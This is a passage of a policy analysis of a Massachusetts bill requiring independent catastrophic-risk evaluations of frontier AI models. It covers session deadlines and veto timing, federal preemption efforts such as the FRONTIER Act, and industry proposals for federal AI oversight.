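The bill is also competing with others for legislators' time. On 17 November, House majority leader Michael Moran said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 outstanding bills, as Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations*. By 3 December, 12 bills were in conference. Mendelsohn reports that Michlewitz also doubted lawmakers would finish them all, while Rodrigues was optimistic. Katzen (2026) reports in *Beacon Hill Roll Call* that neither chamber held a roll call from 23 to 27 November. That was Thanksgiving week, so the lack of roll calls is weak evidence that the talks had stalled.

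### The deadline of 5 January

Lisinski and Mendelsohn both say the session ends on 5 January 2027. This matches the state constitution, under which a new legislature meets on the first Wednesday in January (6 January in 2027) and the old one dissolves the day before. Any bill that has not reached Healey by then expires.

The governor has ten days to act on a bill, so one that reaches her on the last day of the session can still become law. In January 2021, Governor Charlie Baker signed an economic development bill about a week after lawmakers passed it at the end of their session. He vetoed a climate bill passed in the same final days, and the new legislature had to pass it again.

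If Healey received the bill on 5 January, she would have until 15 January to sign it. A bill that the governor neither signs nor returns within ten days becomes law if the legislature is still in session, but not if it has dissolved.

A late agreement would also prevent lawmakers from overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Healey signed the bill on 12 January but vetoed the AI section, the legislature that passed it would no longer be sitting and could not restore the section. To guarantee a chance to override her, lawmakers would have to deliver the bill before 26 December. Supporters of the evaluations therefore have good reason to want a deal by Christmas, even though the official deadline is later.

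### Attracting AI companies while regulating them

The Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill is also meant to attract the AI industry. The version printed in July includes $75 million in grants for developing and using AI in fields such as health care, life sciences and robotics. It includes another $100 million for defense technology, including AI, and $25 million for robotics research.

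Very few likely recipients would need an evaluation. A robotics company with $30 million in sales that builds its product on Claude does not train a frontier model, so the AI act would put no duties on it. The conflict is greater for the few large developers the state might hope to attract, but they would have to comply wherever they put their offices.

"We can have a robust AI economy and have adequate guardrails," Finegold said in Boston on 29 September, according to Moberg. That seems right for this bill, because its thresholds exclude almost all of the companies it would subsidize. The more serious risk is that a large developer would keep its most advanced models out of Massachusetts to avoid the law. That would hurt local companies that use those models, but the developer would also lose their business.

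Finegold said at the same event that states were acting because "the federal government is not doing anything". That is largely true of binding rules on catastrophic risk, but Congress had dozens of AI bills before it, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

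### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state law by passing a conflicting federal law or by expressly forbidding states to regulate a subject. The table shows the main attempts since 2025 to limit state AI laws.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, summer 2025 | Would have blocked them for ten years | Senate removed the provision, 99 to 1 |
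| Defense bill, late 2025 | Would have blocked them | Congress dropped the provision |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lets the federal government sue states and withhold some funds | Courts were hearing challenges in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would have blocked rules on developing models for three years | Sponsors replaced the relevant parts with the FRONTIER Act |
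| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would block rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | In House committees |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |

The executive order matters because it does not depend on Congress. In it, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to withhold money, including rural broadband funding, from states that keep laws the government considers burdensome (Office of Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

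A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to convince a judge that the Massachusetts law was invalid. A lawsuit could still delay the evaluations for months. But the order has not deterred many legislatures. Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The Great American AI Act

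On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that because companies build AI systems in one state and use them in all 50, protection should not depend on where a person lives.

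On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the ban, in a letter led by state senators Michael Moore of Massachusetts and Louis Blessing of Ohio. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. They warned that companies would use the ban against laws on copyright, discrimination and privacy, and that Congress had no comprehensive protections to put in their place.

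Two days later, a large coalition of advocacy groups and unions attacked the distinction between developing a model and deploying it. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that a company that must stop its model from helping with a biological weapon has to change how it trains the model, so almost any safety rule could count as a rule about development. They also argued that the threat of a long lawsuit might deter a state attorney general from enforcing a valid law.

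The distinction would be hard to apply to the Massachusetts evaluations. The state could argue that an evaluation regulates neither, because it does not tell a company how to train a model or forbid its release. A developer would reply that evaluators must examine internal models and the automation of AI research, which are both part of development. The developer would probably have the better case, because supporters had presented the draft as a federal replacement for the California, New York and Illinois laws.

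### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a few hours before the Massachusetts Senate passed its bill. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the Massachusetts bill, and both use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer to have a yearly outside compliance audit. A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organization* to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

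The verifier would report at least every six months, compared with every 120 days in Massachusetts. In most other ways, the federal system would be stronger:

- The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke a license if a verifier lost its independence or approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected.
- The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay it by arguing over a draft.
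- Each day of a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for the penalty.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days. A final one could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Massachusetts officials could not suspend a model.

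Developers would still hire their own verifiers, so some pressure to be lenient would remain. But a verifier that missed a serious danger could lose its license and therefore all of its clients, whereas Amendment 471 has no comparable penalty.

The FRONTIER Act would also require evaluations from fewer companies. It would require them only from very large developers, which over three years have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A developer with revenue of $1 billion a year would have $3 billion over that period, so it would need evaluations in Massachusetts but only a compliance audit under the federal bill.

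Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it would be difficult to pass. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' praise from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action as of early September. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

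### Would the 120-day duty survive?

The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly override the Massachusetts evaluations. Under the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, one of which is outside assessment, audit or evaluation of a developer's work on catastrophic risk. This area expressly includes requirements to give outsiders access to a model for this purpose.

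Massachusetts would have two arguments left, neither strong. The first is that its law would not be "new" if it took effect before the federal one. But the federal law would ban *enforcing* state laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones too, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

The state could also point out that the federal bill covers evaluations of a developer's activities, policies and compliance, but does not separately list evaluations of the model itself. The bill might therefore seem not to cover an evaluator who tested only what a model could do. But the Massachusetts evaluator must also assess the developer's safeguards and risk report, which the bill plainly covers, so a court would probably treat the model tests as part of the same evaluation.

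The federal bill would also preempt most of the Massachusetts AI act, including the compliance audit, the published framework, the risk report and incident reporting. The protection for employees who report problems has a better chance of surviving, because the three areas the bill would preempt do not clearly include retaliation.

The sponsors narrowed the ban considerably between June and July. The FRONTIER Act keeps state authority, within limits, over consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and the safety of minors, which addresses many of the objections in the legislators' letter. But the narrower ban still directly covers the Massachusetts evaluations.

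Under one exception, states could still set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy. Massachusetts could therefore refuse to buy a model unless an outsider had evaluated it within the past 120 days. Developers that did not want state contracts could ignore the rule, but a few large states acting together might have enough buying power to persuade them to comply.

### A gap between the state and federal evaluations

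The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but the federal evaluations would begin much later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, Massachusetts would lose the power to enforce its evaluation requirement that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write rules for licensing verifiers.

If it licensed the first available verifier on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. The first report might arrive six months later, in June 2029. For more than two years, no US law would have produced a required evaluation of catastrophic risk, even though Massachusetts would have been ready to start in mid-2027.

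The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill overall, wants to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would fix the problem and still create a single national standard. Congress could let each state requirement expire on the day the matching federal one takes effect.

### The White House and the Senate

The White House has generally wanted to limit state AI laws. In June, it offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and unauthorized digital copies of people if Congress would block state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026). Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

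In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A general override would probably cover the Massachusetts evaluations, but that depends on the exact wording.

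Moberg wrote on 2 October that there was still no formal federal framework for AI safeguards. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days before the Massachusetts session does. Any federal bill not passed by then will also expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Congress is unlikely to override the Massachusetts law before Healey decides whether to sign it. The next Congress would have about six months before 1 July 2027, the most natural start date for the evaluations. That is a short time to pass a major bill, but supporters of an override could again try to attach it to a budget or defense bill that Congress has to pass.

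### Using federal compliance to meet state rules

If Congress creates federal duties without overriding state ones, developers might have to do similar work twice. For incident reports, S.3178 lets developers satisfy the state's requirements by complying with federal ones.

Amendment 471 has no matching clause for evaluations or audits, so a company that had just finished a thorough federal review would still have to get an independent evaluation for Massachusetts.

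The Illinois clause that accepts equivalent federal audits is a partial model for a Massachusetts clause on evaluations. A federal review every six months is less frequent than the Massachusetts schedule, so the state might accept it in place of one evaluation and still require the others. The clause should also require a public report. Otherwise, a company could replace a public evaluation with a voluntary federal review whose results are not published.

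Such a clause would help only if the state law remained in force, so it would not protect the evaluations from a federal law that barred them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

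The Massachusetts proposal includes the first two of these but not the others. It allows evaluators to work inside a company but does not require it, and it includes no waiting period or power to block a model. If a developer finished a much stronger model on 1 March, Amodei's plan would bar it from using the model to build a successor until sometime between 30 April and 30 May. Under the Massachusetts proposal, it could start on 2 March, and the next evaluation might not begin until the end of June.

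The waiting period would give evaluators a chance to find a problem before the model had shaped its successor. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 77 days, so one of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Amodei's plan would therefore make evaluations more useful, but it would also be a much greater burden on a company racing its competitors.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

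OpenAI would rather have federal experts assess the most dangerous capabilities, as Lehane argued in July. The Massachusetts proposal and the FRONTIER Act rely mainly on private evaluators instead. Federal experts would have access to classified information and would not depend on the developer's fees. But a federal agency answers to a president, who might want a favorable result for an American company or a harsh one for a company he dislikes. Private evaluators who publish their findings would be a useful check on that, so there is a reasonable case for having both.
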